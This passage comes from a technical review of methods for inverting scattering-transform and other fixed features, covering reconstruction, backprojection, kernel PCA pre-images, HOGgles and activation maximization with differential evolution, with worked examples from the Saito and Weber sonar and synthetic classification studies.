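| 3 | 8 | 3.39 | Good |
| 4 | 16 | 1.63 | Good |
| 5 | 32 | 0.67 | Several corners and borders missing |
| 6 | 64 | 0.25 | Several corners and borders missing |
| 7 | 128 | 0.09 | Some textures only, with unrelated colour channels |

The reconstructions get worse once there are fewer coefficients than pixels. At J = 5 and J = 6, the original and its reconstruction still have almost identical features, so the transform has lost the corners that are missing from the reconstruction. The remaining details are blurry or misplaced, as expected after averaging over a wide window. The result for J = 7 is harder to interpret because the features no longer match as closely, and Oyallon and colleagues attribute some of the artefacts to how their program handles very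 large wavelets.

*Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions* (2026) describes this loss of position as prohibitive for tasks that assign a label to every pixel. In Zhang and colleagues' texture model, however, a reconstruction of a pebble texture is still successful if every pebble is in a different place.

The number of coefficients is only a rough guide to reconstruction quality, because the content of the image matters too. Mallat recovered a sparse image almost perfectly from its transform. With the same transform, the reconstruction of a motorcycle picture, which has less sparse wavelet responses, was very different from the original and lost patterns that most classifiers would need. Narrowing the window until there were as many coefficients as pixels made the reconstruction good.

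A user can also leave out some features to see what they contribute. In Mallat's experiments, images reconstructed from first-order coefficients alone resembled Gaussian noise with the right mix of scales and orientations. Most of the geometry, such as the filaments in a turbulent fluid, came from the second-order coefficients.

*Musical Metamerism with Time–Frequency Scattering* (2026) applies the same search to sounds, using joint time-frequency scattering. Two scattering orders are enough for this only if the averaging window is short.

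### Running the transform backward with stored phases

*Visualizing and Improving Scattering Networks* (Cotter and Kingsbury, 2017) runs the transform backward instead of searching. It adapts this idea from a method for visualizing convolutional networks. The aim is to see which pattern in the image produced one large coefficient, rather than to recover the whole image.

On the forward pass, the program saves the phase of every filtered sample before taking the modulus. It then sets all coefficients except one to zero and works backward through the steps. It spreads the remaining coefficient over its averaging window, multiplies the result by the saved phases, and filters it with a mirrored copy of the wavelet. For a second-order coefficient, it repeats the last two steps with the first wavelet and its phases.

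The resulting picture is the gradient of the coefficient at this particular image, multiplied by the size of the coefficient. The signs or phases in that gradient come from the original image, not from the coefficient. For example, the feature |x₁ − x₂| equals 2 for both (2, 0) and (0, 2), but running the transform backward gives (2, −2) for the first and (−2, 2) for the second, entirely because the stored signs differ. Cotter and Kingsbury illustrate this for images with pairs of shapes. The two shapes in a pair have almost uncorrelated pixels but produce the same magnitude, so only the stored phase can determine which one appears.

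A sharp picture from this method is therefore no evidence that the features could have produced it without the image. Similar pictures from different images are better evidence. To look for such similarities, Cotter and Kingsbury ran the validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, through a transform with four scales and six orientations. For each path, they projected back the nine largest responses.

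First-order paths produced pictures of edges along the direction of the wavelet, much like the filters in the first layer of a trained network. Second-order paths also produced edges when both wavelets had the same orientation. When the orientations were far apart, for example 15° and 105°, the pictures looked more like checkerboards. The second layer of VGG, a trained convolutional network, responded to some edges, but also to corners, crosses and curves.

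Cotter and Kingsbury suggest that this difference may explain why a scattering classifier reached only about 83% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs, while a convolutional network reached 93%. They designed new filters that combine orientations and respond to corners and curves, but they did not test whether these filters improve classification, so their explanation is unconfirmed.

### Training a network to invert the features

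Angles and Mallat train a neural network G, called a generator, to turn features back into images. Training minimizes the average absolute error over the training images xᵢ:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − G(Φ(xᵢ))‖₁

Here Φ(x) is a compressed version of the scattering features. Each colour image has 128 × 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers, and the scattering transform with a 16-pixel window produces about 80,000 coefficients. A linear step then reduces these to 512 numbers, which are the generator's only input.

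Many images share almost the same 512 numbers, but the generator outputs only one. It learns which one to produce from the training images, so its output depends on both the features and what such images usually look like. To test how much the generator relies on having seen an image in training, Angles and Mallat compared its reconstructions of 65,536 training images with those of 16,384 new ones. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. Higher is better, and a drop of 3 dB means the mean squared error roughly doubles.

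| Images | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Random polygons | 42.43 | 34.44 |
| Faces | 25.95 | 21.17 |
| Bedrooms | 21.77 | 18.53 |

The errors are two to six times as large on new images as on training images. Angles and Mallat describe this as a form of memorization. It is useful for storing particular images but less so for finding out what the features contain, because a reconstructed detail may come from the training images rather than from the features.

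Detail missing from a reconstruction is not clear evidence that the features lack it. Angles and Mallat's generator produced reconstructions of faces and bedrooms without fine detail, but when they trained it on only 256 images, it recovered all the fine detail in those images. They therefore attribute the blur to the generator's limited capacity. Their experiments also indicate that the full set of 80,000 coefficients is invertible.

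The same generator can produce new images from random numbers instead of the features of a real image. This works only if the random numbers resemble real features. Angles and Mallat use independent Gaussian numbers, arguing that averaging makes the features nearly Gaussian. But *Modelling nonlinear dependencies in the latent space of inverse scattering* (2022) argues that a 16-pixel window is too small to have this effect, and that the generated images do not closely resemble the training images.

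### From a learned direction to a time-frequency picture

Sometimes it is enough to go only part of the way back from the features to the input. The software package scatseisnet applies scattering to earthquake and volcano recordings. Its tutorial *Scattering coefficients reconstruction* shows how to interpret a direction that an algorithm has learned in the space of scattering coefficients. The example uses a day of ground motion in three channels (east, north and vertical).

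The algorithm is independent component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the coefficients that vary over time as independently of one another as possible. One of these sums follows a tremor. Its weights on the first-order coefficients are all negative, and the largest is near 2 Hz. Its second-order weights have both signs. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so negative weights do not mean that the tremor lowers the coefficients.

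To show what the component represents, the program sets all the other components to zero and converts this one back into scattering coefficients. This step uses the component's activation pattern instead of its weights. The resulting plot shows first-order coefficients by time and frequency. In it, the tremor starts between 9:00 and 12:00 and is strongest around 2 Hz. The tutorial leaves out the second-order coefficients because they are hard to plot over time.

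This procedure does not produce a waveform, but a user who wants one can look up the original recording at the hours when the component is strong. The same conversion would work for the activation pattern of a linear classifier, although there may be no recording that matches the result.

### The pre-image problem for kernel methods

Kernel methods also compute fixed nonlinear features, and they have the same difficulty. With a Gaussian kernel, the feature transform Φ maps each input x to a function, a bump centred on x. The program doesn't need to store this function, because the kernel k(x, z) gives the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(z) directly.

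Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) finds the directions along which these functions vary most. Keeping only the main directions removes noise but turns a single bump into a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training inputs, Σ γᵢ Φ(xᵢ). The pre-image problem is to find an input z for which Φ(z) equals this sum. Usually no such input exists, because the features of an input are always a single bump.

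Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces*, therefore look for the z whose features come closest. Since all bumps have the same norm, this means maximizing Σ γᵢ k(z, xᵢ). Setting the gradient to zero gives

z = Σᵢ γᵢ k(z, xᵢ) xᵢ / Σᵢ γᵢ k(z, xᵢ)

Because z appears on both sides of the equation, the algorithm puts a first guess into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Each guess is a weighted average of the training inputs, with more weight on nearby inputs.

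The weights γᵢ can be negative, and this makes the algorithm unstable. Suppose that the training inputs are the numbers 0 and 1, with weights 1 and −0.9. At a guess of 0.5 the kernel has the same value for both, so it cancels, and the next guess is

(1 · 0 − 0.9 · 1) / (1 − 0.9) = −9

This guess is far from both training inputs. With a weight of −0.99 instead of −0.9, the next guess would be −99. When the denominator gets too small, Mika and colleagues restart from a different guess.

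Here too, the training data supply what the features leave out, since every solution is a combination of training inputs. Mika and colleagues reconstructed a handwritten 3 from up to 20 components. With ordinary PCA the result came to resemble that particular 3, while with kernel PCA it looked like a more typical 3. This helps remove noise. On digits with added Gaussian noise, the best kernel PCA reconstructions had a mean squared error lower by a factor of 1.6 than the best from ordinary PCA. But a user who wants to know what the features preserve about an unusual 3 may see a typical one instead.

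A recent method avoids the iteration. N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, use the fact that the inner product of Φ(x) with a function gives the value of that function at x. If the function simply picks out one coordinate of the input, the inner product gives that coordinate. Applying this to each component leads to a formula for the reconstruction:

x̂ = x̄ + X̃Ac

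The vector c contains the component values, x̄ is the average training input, X̃ contains the training inputs minus x̄, and A contains the weights that define the components. N'konzi and Klus prove that no other map of the form "constant plus matrix times c" has a lower squared error on the training inputs. Each component therefore has one fixed activation pattern for the input itself, which measures how the input varies with that component.

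The formula always gives an answer, even for component values that no input could produce. It would also be of little use for scattering features if every signal were as likely as its negative, because the best single guess would be the average of the two, which is silence.

On points from two nested circles, the formula preserved both circles, while scikit-learn's method moved some points from one circle to the other. But on clean handwritten digits, the scikit-learn method, which learns the inverse map with a second kernel model, had up to 43.6% lower error with Gaussian and polynomial kernels. N'konzi and Klus also give a version of the formula for random Fourier features.

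### HOGgles: pictures from gradient histograms

The best-known inversion of hand-built image features is HOGgles, short for "HOG goggles". It grew out of a puzzling error by an object detector that applied a linear classifier to histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). The detector classified a patch of water as a car with high confidence, for no reason visible in the photograph.

Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012), in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, first tried to match the features by gradient descent on the pixels. This worked poorly, probably because HOG is sensitive to noise and the search has many places to get stuck. Their main method instead learns two linked dictionaries, U for image patches and V for their HOG features, from about a million examples:

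x ≈ Uα and HOG(x) ≈ Vα

Each of the roughly 1,000 entries pairs a small picture in U with its features in V. Given new features, the program finds a combination α of a few entries in V that reproduces them, then combines the corresponding pictures in U with the same α. This takes less than two seconds.

They compared this method with three others. One averages the database images that best match the features, another predicts the pixels by ridge regression, and the third searches combinations of typical image patterns for one whose features match. They also included the standard HOG diagram, which draws short lines in each cell to show the edge directions.

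The human study used 2,000 object windows from the PASCAL VOC 2011 photographs and showed each reconstruction to three people recruited online. After training and a qualifying test, the participants chose among 20 categories, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. A separate group of computer vision PhD students saw only the standard diagrams. The table also gives the correlation between each reconstruction and the original pixels.

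| Picture | Correlation with original | Correct category (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of best matches | 0.671 | 28.2 |
| Ridge regression | 0.656 | 25.8 |
| Direct search | 0.620 | 35.5 |
| Paired dictionaries | 0.637 | 38.3 |
| HOG diagram | not measured | 19.1 |
| HOG diagram, PhD students | not measured | 23.3 |

People recognised twice as many objects from the paired dictionaries as from the standard diagram, and even the specialists did worse with the diagram than other people did with any of the reconstructions. Bicycles were an exception. The diagram shows their round wheels well, and 40.5% of the answers based on it were correct, against 30.7% for the dictionaries.

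The two measures rank the methods differently. Ridge regression returns roughly the average of all the images that fit the features. Edges fall in slightly different places in these images, so the average is blurred. It correlates well with the original pixels but is hard to recognise, so pixel error alone would have been a poor way to judge which picture helps a user.

However, a picture can be easy to recognise without being faithful to the features. When Vondrick and colleagues trained the dictionaries on colour images, the reconstructions often had the right colours for grass and sky, although HOG does not explicitly encode colour. The dictionaries had learned which colours usually go with which textures. For indoor scenes and man-made objects, the colours were arbitrary.

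A detail can also be missing from the reconstruction but present in the features. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, tried a much slower method that adds random triangles to an image and keeps those that improve the match. After a few days, it showed more fine detail than the dictionaries did. They also produced several reconstructions from one set of features by penalizing each new one for resembling the earlier ones. For a photograph of a man, his head and the edges behind him shift slightly between versions. A user can see from these differences what the features do not determine, which a single reconstruction would not show.

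When Vondrick and colleagues inverted the features of the detector's most confident mistakes, the water looked like a car, and other false alarms looked like people or chairs. They concluded that the features caused these errors, and that more data or a better learning algorithm would probably not correct them.

A second human study tested this idea by having people do the detector's task using only the reconstructions. For each of several categories, 25 people judged each of about 5,000 windows that the detector had picked out, about 20% of which contained the object. They ranked the windows about as well as the detector for cars, slightly better for chairs and slightly worse for people. With the original photographs of the chair windows, they were nearly perfect, so a lot of information was lost between the photograph and the reconstruction.

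The study cannot show how much of that loss is due to HOG, because the dictionaries also discard some detail. Two feature vectors whose reconstructions look alike can still differ in ways that a classifier could use. For cats, people looking at reconstructions clearly outperformed the detector, so the features still contained useful information that the detector had not learned to use.

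## Synthesizing the input that a path or a class responds to most

Reconstruction starts from features that a real input produced, but a classifier's weights usually don't match the features of any input. To see what the classifier responds to, a user can instead search all possible inputs for the one that most increases a chosen coefficient or class score. Neural network researchers call this activation maximization. Weber applied it to scattering coefficients and called it pseudo-inversion.

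### The objective

The target y is a list with one number per feature. To study a single coefficient, Weber sets its entry to 1 and all others to 0. To study a class, Weber uses the class's weight vector as the target. The search then looks for the signal f that minimizes

µ‖f‖² − y·S(f)

The first term penalizes the signal's energy. Without this penalty, scaling up a good signal would always improve the objective. The second term rewards features that align with the target.

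The constant µ matters less than it seems to. Write the signal as f = au, where u has norm 1 and a is its amplitude. Unprocessed scattering coefficients grow in proportion to the signal, so the objective becomes

µa² − a · (y·S(u))

If y·S(u) is positive, the best amplitude for this shape is a = y·S(u)/(2µ), and the objective is then −(y·S(u))²/(4µ). The best shape is therefore the one with the largest y·S(u), whatever the value of µ. Halving µ only doubles the amplitude of the solution. For the feature |x₁ − x₂| with weight 3, the solutions are ±(1.5, −1.5) when µ = 1 and ±(15, −15) when µ = 0.1. Weber chose µ = 0.00001 for single coefficients because it gave signals with values around 1.

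If y·S(u) is not positive for any shape, the best amplitude is zero. This happens whenever all the target's entries are negative, because coefficients of order one and above are never negative. It can also happen when the target has a positive entry, for example when |x₁ − x₂| has a weight of 1 and |x₁| and |x₂| each have a weight of −1. Since |x₁ − x₂| is never larger than |x₁| + |x₂|, the weighted sum is never positive, and the best signal is again zero.

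This causes trouble with three or more classes, because adding the same vector to every class's weights changes the targets but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, a coefficient with weights of −3, −1 and −2 counts against all three synthesized signals, but it counts against none of them if 3 is added to each weight. Using the difference between two classes' weights is again safer.

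The scaling argument also fails if the program divides the coefficients by their norm. Making the signal quieter then lowers the energy penalty without changing the features, so there is no best amplitude. When Weber tested normalized coefficients on a plain wavelet transform, the result looked nothing like the expected wavelet.

Weber presents the objective as equivalent to matching the target as closely as possible, with the same charge for energy. But expanding the mismatch gives

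‖S(f) − y‖² = ‖S(f)‖² − 2y·S(f) + ‖y‖²

and the term ‖S(f)‖² has no counterpart in Weber's objective. It would penalize activity in coefficients whose target is zero. Without it, such activity costs nothing beyond the energy of the signal.

### Why following the gradient fails

As long as no filtered sample changes sign, y·S(f) is a linear function of the signal, so the search problem is easy and has one solution. But each combination of signs can have its own solution, so a gradient search may stop at a poor one.

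Two samples are enough to show this. The weights are 2 for |x₁|, 2 for |x₂| and 1 for |x₁ − x₂|, and µ is ½.

| Signs and order of the samples | Best signal there | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive, first larger | (3, 1) | −5 |
| Both positive, second larger | (1, 3) | −5 |
| First positive, second negative | (3, −3) | −9 |

Reversing the signs of both samples gives three more solutions with the same objective values. A gradient search that starts with two positive samples ends at (3, 1) or (1, 3). To get from (3, 1) to the better solution (3, −3), it would have to pass through signals whose second sample is zero, where the objective is −4.5 at best.

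A real filter bank has far more signs. Weber tried several standard optimizers, and none converged in a reasonable time. Weber attributes this to the solutions oscillating rapidly, so that each step flips the sign at different samples. The search then has to try combinations of signs even though the gradient is available.

Gradients of scattering coefficients are still useful for other purposes. Oyallon and colleagues used them to reconstruct a photograph. Mitcheltree, Lostanlen and colleagues (2026) report in *SCRAPL* that the distance between two signals' scattering coefficients gives informative gradients for training neural networks. They use randomly chosen paths to reduce the amount of computation. In both cases, the target features came from a real signal. Many such applications also use complex wavelets, whose phases change continuously instead of flipping.

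### Differential evolution

Weber instead used differential evolution, which needs only the value of the objective. It keeps a population of candidate signals and tries to improve each candidate X in turn:

1. Pick three other candidates X₁, X₂ and X₃ at random and compute V = X₁ + F(X₂ − X₃), where F sets the size of the change.
2. Build a trial signal Y by taking each coordinate from either X or V at random, with a probability that belongs to the candidate.
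3. If Y has a lower objective than X, put it in X's place. Otherwise keep X and draw a new F and a new probability.

Suppose X is the poor solution (3, 1) from the table. If the other three candidates are (1, 0), (2, −1) and (0, 1), and F is ½, then V = (2, −1). Taking the first coordinate from X and the second from V gives Y = (3, −1). Its objective is −7, lower than X's −5, so Y replaces X. This changes the sign of the candidate's second sample without passing through the worse signals in between.

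Weber adapted the method to signals in three ways. The first was to describe each candidate by its discrete cosine transform (the strengths of the cosines that add up to it) rather than by its samples. Candidates mixed this way keep the frequencies already present in the population, instead of becoming jagged as smooth signals do when their samples are mixed. This made the search faster on average, though it did not help in every run.

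Weber also started from coloured noise, which is weaker at high frequencies. The wavelets respond very little at the highest frequencies, so noise there would take a long time to disappear. The program divides the random strength at frequency number k by (k + 1)^α, with α drawn between 0.5 and 3 for each candidate.

The third change was to disturb the worst fifth of the population every four minutes so that the search could escape poor solutions. One second-order coefficient took roughly four minutes to converge, so synthesizing an input for one output position on each of the 154 paths in the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel classifier would take about ten hours.

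### What single coefficients respond to

At order zero, the search returned the averaging filter, centred on the output position. This is expected because the coefficient is a weighted sum of the samples, and for a given input energy, such a sum is largest when the input is proportional to the weights.

At order one, each low-frequency solution is the wavelet itself. At higher frequencies, where the wavelet is much shorter than the averaging window, the solutions contain several overlapping copies of it, because spreading a fixed amount of energy across the window raises the average. For example, four separate copies at half the height have the same energy as one full-height wavelet. Each adds half as much to the average as the original, so together they add twice as much, provided they all fit under the window. Copies further from the centre add less, so the best signal fades out on both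 sides. With Gaussian-derivative wavelets, the high-frequency solutions are close to a sine wave that swells and fades. Morlet solutions spread less, because the averaging windows in that transform are narrower.

The sign of these solutions is arbitrary, and Weber flipped some of them to make them easier to compare with the wavelet. With Morlet wavelets the phase is arbitrary too, so some solutions are shifted versions of the wavelet's real part. Many Mexican-hat solutions are close to zero where the wavelet peaks. Weber suggests that more copies may fit under the window when they move off-centre.

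At order two, the solutions no longer resemble either wavelet. For Morlet wavelets, they are oscillations near λ₁ whose amplitude follows the second wavelet. With λ₁ between 203 and 238 Hz and λ₂ between 24.3 and 51.3 Hz, each solution consists of about three bursts. Raising λ₁ makes the oscillation inside the bursts faster, and raising λ₂ moves the bursts closer together. The bursts are one cycle of λ₂ apart, which is 41 milliseconds at 24.3 Hz and 19 milliseconds at 51.3 Hz. At this spacing, the second wavelet has the same phase at each burst, so their contributions add up. A burst half a cycle later would partly cancel the others.

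Some Morlet solutions also contain energy well above and below λ₁, mostly when λ₂ is over about 70 Hz. Weber calls this feature inconsistent, but the modulation probably causes it. An oscillation that varies in strength, like a tone with tremolo, has components on both sides of its own frequency. On the path (171 Hz, 88.4 Hz), these components would be near 83 and 259 Hz, far enough from 171 Hz to show up in other bands.

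Real wavelets give less regular results. After the first modulus the curve is never negative, so it cannot match the negative parts of a real second wavelet, and the closest it can get there is zero. The first derivative of a Gaussian has one positive and one negative half, so its solutions have most of their activity on the left and little or none on the right. The Mexican-hat solutions look more like the Morlet ones, with a strong central burst and fainter ones beside it.

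Weber also tried targets with two nonzero entries. For two first-order coefficients, one at 120 Hz early in the signal and one at 299 Hz late in it, the solution contains two separate bursts, and doubling one weight makes the corresponding burst visibly stronger. For two second-order coefficients, the bursts are still separate, but the effect of doubling a weight is less clear, and the largest coefficient in the result is not one of the two targets.

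### Large coefficients and sharp edges in images

A large second-order coefficient can indicate a sharp edge in an image. In *Beyond sparse denoising in frames*, Cuvelle-Magar and Mallat (2025) use this property to remove noise from images made of smooth regions with clear outlines. They compare this step to activation maximization in neural networks, which can reveal the pattern a neuron detects by maximizing its response.

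The first complex wavelet and modulus turn an edge into a narrow ridge of large values. Because of how the filters are scaled, applying the second wavelet cannot increase the sum of absolute values over the image. The sum shrinks least when the ridge is so narrow that the second wavelet's phase hardly changes across it. For a ridge of given total strength, maximizing the second-order coefficients therefore makes the edge sharper. This happens when the two wavelets have the same orientation and, less strongly, when their orientations differ by 45°.

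When the two wavelets are perpendicular, the second one varies along the edge instead of across it, so its response is small on a smooth outline and large at a corner. Cuvelle-Magar and Mallat therefore minimize the coefficients of perpendicular pairs and maximize the others. They add a term that keeps the result close to the noisy picture.

On one test picture, this raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio from 16.01 to 34.55 decibels, compared with 32.21 for a method that only minimizes first-order coefficients. The edges were sharper but the corners were no better, and a trained convolutional network performed much better overall. The meaning of these second-order coefficients depends on the angle between the two wavelets, which is useful for explanation.

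### Signals synthesized from class weights

To synthesize a signal for each class, Weber used the lasso weights from the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel task as targets. The cylinder signal roughly marks an edge on the left and another on the right. The bell signal climbs from left to right, and the funnel signal is more active towards the front. The bell and funnel signals both contain high frequencies throughout, which Weber attributes to the wide averaging window.

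Weber then compared the features of these signals with the weights, and the funnel's matched best. The cylinder's features have roughly the right frequencies but spread over too much time, and the negative weight on the path (20.7 Hz, 17.4 Hz) pushed them towards higher values of λ₂. The bell's features only vaguely resemble its weights. The one path with a strongly positive weight, (69.4 Hz, 98.2 Hz), is somewhat active, but much of the signal's energy is around (20.7 Hz, 17.4 Hz).

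In the version of the task with random shifts, none of the three signals is clear when plotted over time. The bell signal has low λ₁ and high λ₂, while the funnel signal is high in both. This distinction is weak, and the classifier often confuses the two classes.

### The sonar study

The method was intended for sonar. In *Underwater object classification using scattering transform of sonar signals*, Saito and Weber wanted to find unexploded shells on the seabed, which are too small and return echoes too noisy for people to recognise them in sonar images. Their real recordings come from an experiment off Florida in which a sonar moved along a rail past 14 objects partly buried in mud.

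They also simulated echoes to change one property of an object at a time. The simulation is two-dimensional, has no seabed, and treats the object as a fluid with its own speed of sound. In the material task, the object is always a triangle with one-metre sides, and the speed of sound inside it is either 2,000 or 2,500 metres per second. In the shape task, the speed is always 2,000 metres per second, and the object is either the triangle or a "shark fin" made by deforming it.

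The classifier was again logistic regression with the lasso. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. Saito and Weber added noise to the echoes and averaged the results over ten random splits into training and test halves.

| Task | Fourier magnitudes | Coarser scattering | Finer scattering |
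|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.993 | 0.978 | 0.99994 |
| Shape | 0.775 | 0.886 | 0.998 |

Material is easier to classify than shape because the speed of sound in the object changes the timing of the echoes. Sound that crosses an object one metre wide and returns takes 1 millisecond at the lower speed and 0.8 milliseconds at the higher one, and this difference is detectable even with Fourier magnitudes. The shape task has no such simple clue, because the triangle and the shark fin are about the same size. On the real recordings, where the task was to separate shells and their replicas from objects such as a rock and a scuba tank, scattering scored 0.949 and Fourier magnitudes scored 0.819.

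Saito and Weber suggest that the coarser transform did worse on materials because it could not separate frequencies finely enough. This is hard to check because the published settings disagree. The paper lists 8, 8 and 1 wavelets per octave for the coarser transform's three filter banks, while Weber's thesis lists 1 for each, yet both report the same results. The finer transform has 8, 4 and 4. The explanation fits the thesis's settings better, because under the paper's settings both transforms have 8 wavelets per octave in the first bank.

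In the thesis, Weber synthesized signals for both simulated tasks, using classifiers with two orders. With only two classes there is one weight vector β, so β is the target for one class and −β for the other. (The times and frequencies below assume 1,000 samples per second, so they are not those of the physical echoes.)

The material classifier's most important first-order weights are very close together. The one for the slower material is at 15.5 Hz and about 220 milliseconds, and the one for the faster material is at 16.4 Hz and about 190 milliseconds. The physics predicts a later response at a lower frequency for slower sound.

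The signal for the slower material is the easiest of the four to read. It has noise, then a pulse, a gap and trailing oscillations, much like a real echo from that class. Unlike a real echo, it keeps oscillating to the end, probably because the echoes in the training set arrive at very different times. The signal for the faster material contains too much high-frequency energy to read as a waveform.

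The shape signals are harder to interpret. The shark fin's signal is positive throughout, with a sharp peak at about 500 milliseconds and a dip where the real echoes are active. Weber takes this as some indication that shark-fin echoes are more positive on average and change more abruptly, and finds some support for it in the examples. The triangle's signal oscillates at lower frequencies within part of the same period. Weber concludes that most of these signals exaggerate the differences between the classes rather than show what a typical echo looks like. Logistic regression learns only the differences, so Weber proposes trying the weights of linear discriminant analysis next.

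### Energy on paths with zero weight

For the slower material, neighbouring paths have weights of opposite sign, so the search had to raise the coefficients on the paths (12.3 Hz, 31.0 Hz) and (13.8 Hz, 31.0 Hz) while keeping others near them low. The largest coefficients in the resulting signal are on (12.3 Hz, 9.74 Hz) and (13.8 Hz, 9.74 Hz), although the classifier gives both paths a weight of zero.

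The same thing happens with two samples. The table gives the best signals for two sets of weights, again with µ = ½. The features are the magnitudes of the samples' difference, the first sample and the second sample.

| Weights | Best signal | Features |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | (3, −3) | 6, 3, 3 |
| 3, −2, 0 | (1, −3) | 4, 1, 3 |

In the first row, the features with zero weight are already active. In the second row, the negative weight penalizes the first sample, so most of the difference has to come from the second sample. The second sample's feature rises from half the size of the main feature to three quarters of it, even though its weight is still zero.

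In the shape task, the classifier favours the triangle when the coefficient on (12.3 Hz, 13.8 Hz) is high and the one on (12.3 Hz, 15.5 Hz) is low. The filters on these paths overlap heavily, and the synthesized signal has relatively large coefficients across many other low-frequency paths. A user who looks for the largest coefficients of a synthesized signal may therefore pick paths that the classifier ignores.

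### Maximizing the class probability

In their 2025 paper, Saito and Weber replaced the alignment with the class probability. For class k, they look for the signal x that minimizes

1/pₖ(x) + µ‖x‖₁ + ν‖∇x‖₂

The second term penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the samples, so it favours signals that are mostly zero. The third penalizes differences between neighbouring samples, so it favours smooth signals. The search again uses differential evolution on cosines, starting from pink noise, whose power is inversely proportional to frequency.

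The first term depends on the weights only through the class probabilities, so adding the same vector to every class's weights no longer affects the result. Raising the probability from 1% to 50% lowers this term from 100 to 2, but raising it from 99% to 99.99% lowers it by only about 0.01. Once the class is nearly certain, the search gains more by reducing the penalties, which it can do by removing parts of the signal that contribute little. Both constants can therefore affect the shape of the result, unlike the µ in pseudo-inversion. A larger µ leaves fewer active stretches, and a larger ν smooths them. Saito and Weber do not report the values they used, but they found that without the two penalties the objective is too rough for the search to converge.

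On the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel task, the new signals are easier to interpret than the earlier ones. The bell's signal is active around the point where bells suddenly end, the funnel's around the point where funnels suddenly start, and the cylinder's at both edges. The weight maps revealed only that a bell mostly lacks a spike at the front.

None of the three signals shows the whole pulse, and the likely reasons are the sparsity penalty and the choice of wavelet. A full pulse has many nonzero samples, which the penalty discourages. The Mexican hat wavelet responds to curvature, so when it is much shorter than the pulse, it gives no response on a flat top or a straight slope. With this transform, most of the information about the pulse's shape is therefore at the pulse's ends.

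### A class marked by a missing component

The second test uses the triangular waveforms, a classic problem that Saito and Weber lengthened from 21 samples to 128. There are three triangles of height 6, with peaks at samples 43, 64 and 85. Each reaches zero 42 samples from its peak. Every signal is a random mixture of two of them plus noise:

- Class 1: u·h₁ + (1 − u)·h₂ + ε
- Class 2: u·h₁ + (1 − u)·h₃ + ε
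- Class 3: u·h₂ + (1 − u)·h₃ + ε

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and ε is noise with a standard deviation of 1. With the same settings as before, the classifier correctly classified 88.9% of 3,000 new signals.

The synthesized signal for class 1 has its energy around the peaks of h₁ and h₂, and the one for class 3 around the peaks of h₂ and h₃. The signal for class 2 is distinguished by its lack of such a concentration around h₂, although by analogy one would expect it to have energy around h₁ and h₃. Saito and Weber explain that energy there would have confused class 2 with the other two classes, and suggest that looking for feature "suppressors" is sometimes better than looking for features.

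This explanation is incomplete, because it would apply equally to class 1, which shares h₁ with class 2 and h₂ with class 3. The corners of the triangles probably account for the difference. A short Mexican hat responds at corners, and the modulus makes upward and downward corners look alike. The foot of h₁ is at sample 85, exactly where h₃ has its peak, and the foot of h₃ is at sample 43, where h₁ has its peak. Leaving out the two ends of the signal, the noiseless mixtures have corners at these samples:

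| Class | Corners |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22, 43, 64, 85, 106 |
| 2 | 43, 85 |
| 3 | 22, 43, 64, 85, 106 |

Activity at 43 or 85 can occur in any class, although its strength varies. Class 2 has no unique corner, but it is the only class without a corner at 64, the peak of h₂. Every noiseless class 2 signal is a straight line between 43 and 85.

A stretch of a synthesized signal may be quiet because activity there would lower the probability of the class, or because activity there made no difference and the sparsity penalty removed it. To find out which, a user could add a small triangle at sample 64 and see whether the probability of class 2 falls.

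Saito and Weber also report that each of the estimated features "gave us essentially perfect classification rate of 99.99%", but they do not make clear what was classified. The figure may be the probability that the classifier gives to each synthesized signal, which would unsurprisingly be near 100% because the search was designed to maximize it. It cannot be the accuracy on a set of new signals. When u is close to 0 or 1, a signal is almost a single noisy triangle that two classes have in common, so every method must misclassify more than 0.01% of new signals.

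### Later work

Differential evolution may not be necessary for the new objective. In preliminary experiments, Saito and Weber got similar results about ten times faster with PRIMA, a modern implementation of Michael Powell's optimization methods, which also work without derivatives. An earlier package of Powell's methods had failed on Weber's original objective, so the added penalties may have made the problem easier.

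Saito and Weber presented the method at the 2025 IEEE Workshop on Statistical Signal Processing, with results for the two synthetic problems but not for sonar. They plan to choose µ and ν automatically, try constraints other than sparsity and smoothness, and study how the type and number of wavelets affect the result. They note that the objective should also work with any other model that outputs class probabilities, including a neural network. The results for single coefficients may appear separately, since Weber's online publication list, *Papers*, includes an article in preparation based on that chapter of the thesis.

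## Testing an input-space explanation

A search for a synthesized signal always returns some signal, and a relevance map always highlights something, so neither result alone shows that the explanation is right. The explanation can be wrong in several ways, and different tests detect different errors. The search may have stopped too early, or its penalties may have produced the signal's shape. Even a signal that does maximize the class probability may look unlike any input the classifier receives in practice.

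### Passing the signal back through the transform

The easiest test is to compute the features of the synthesized signal and compare them with the target. Weber did this with mixed results on the classic Cylinder-Bell-Funnel task. The match was somewhat closer on the shifted task, which Weber attributes partly to the sparser weights. But the signals for the shifted task are harder to interpret, so a close match does not guarantee a useful explanation.

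A poor match is ambiguous too, because even the best solution will match a target with negative weights poorly. Comparing the synthesized signal with real ones is more informative. With unprocessed coefficients, the best shape in Weber's method is the one with the largest y·S(x)/‖x‖, where y is the target. A user can compute this ratio for every training signal. If any of them has a larger ratio than the synthesized signal, the search did not find the best shape.

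In the earlier example with weights of 2 for |x₁| and |x₂| and 1 for |x₁ − x₂|, the ratio at the poor solution (3, 1) is 10/√10 = 3.16. The ratio at (1, −1) is 6/√2 = 4.24, so if the training set contains that point, comparing the two ratios reveals the failure even when the best solution is unknown.

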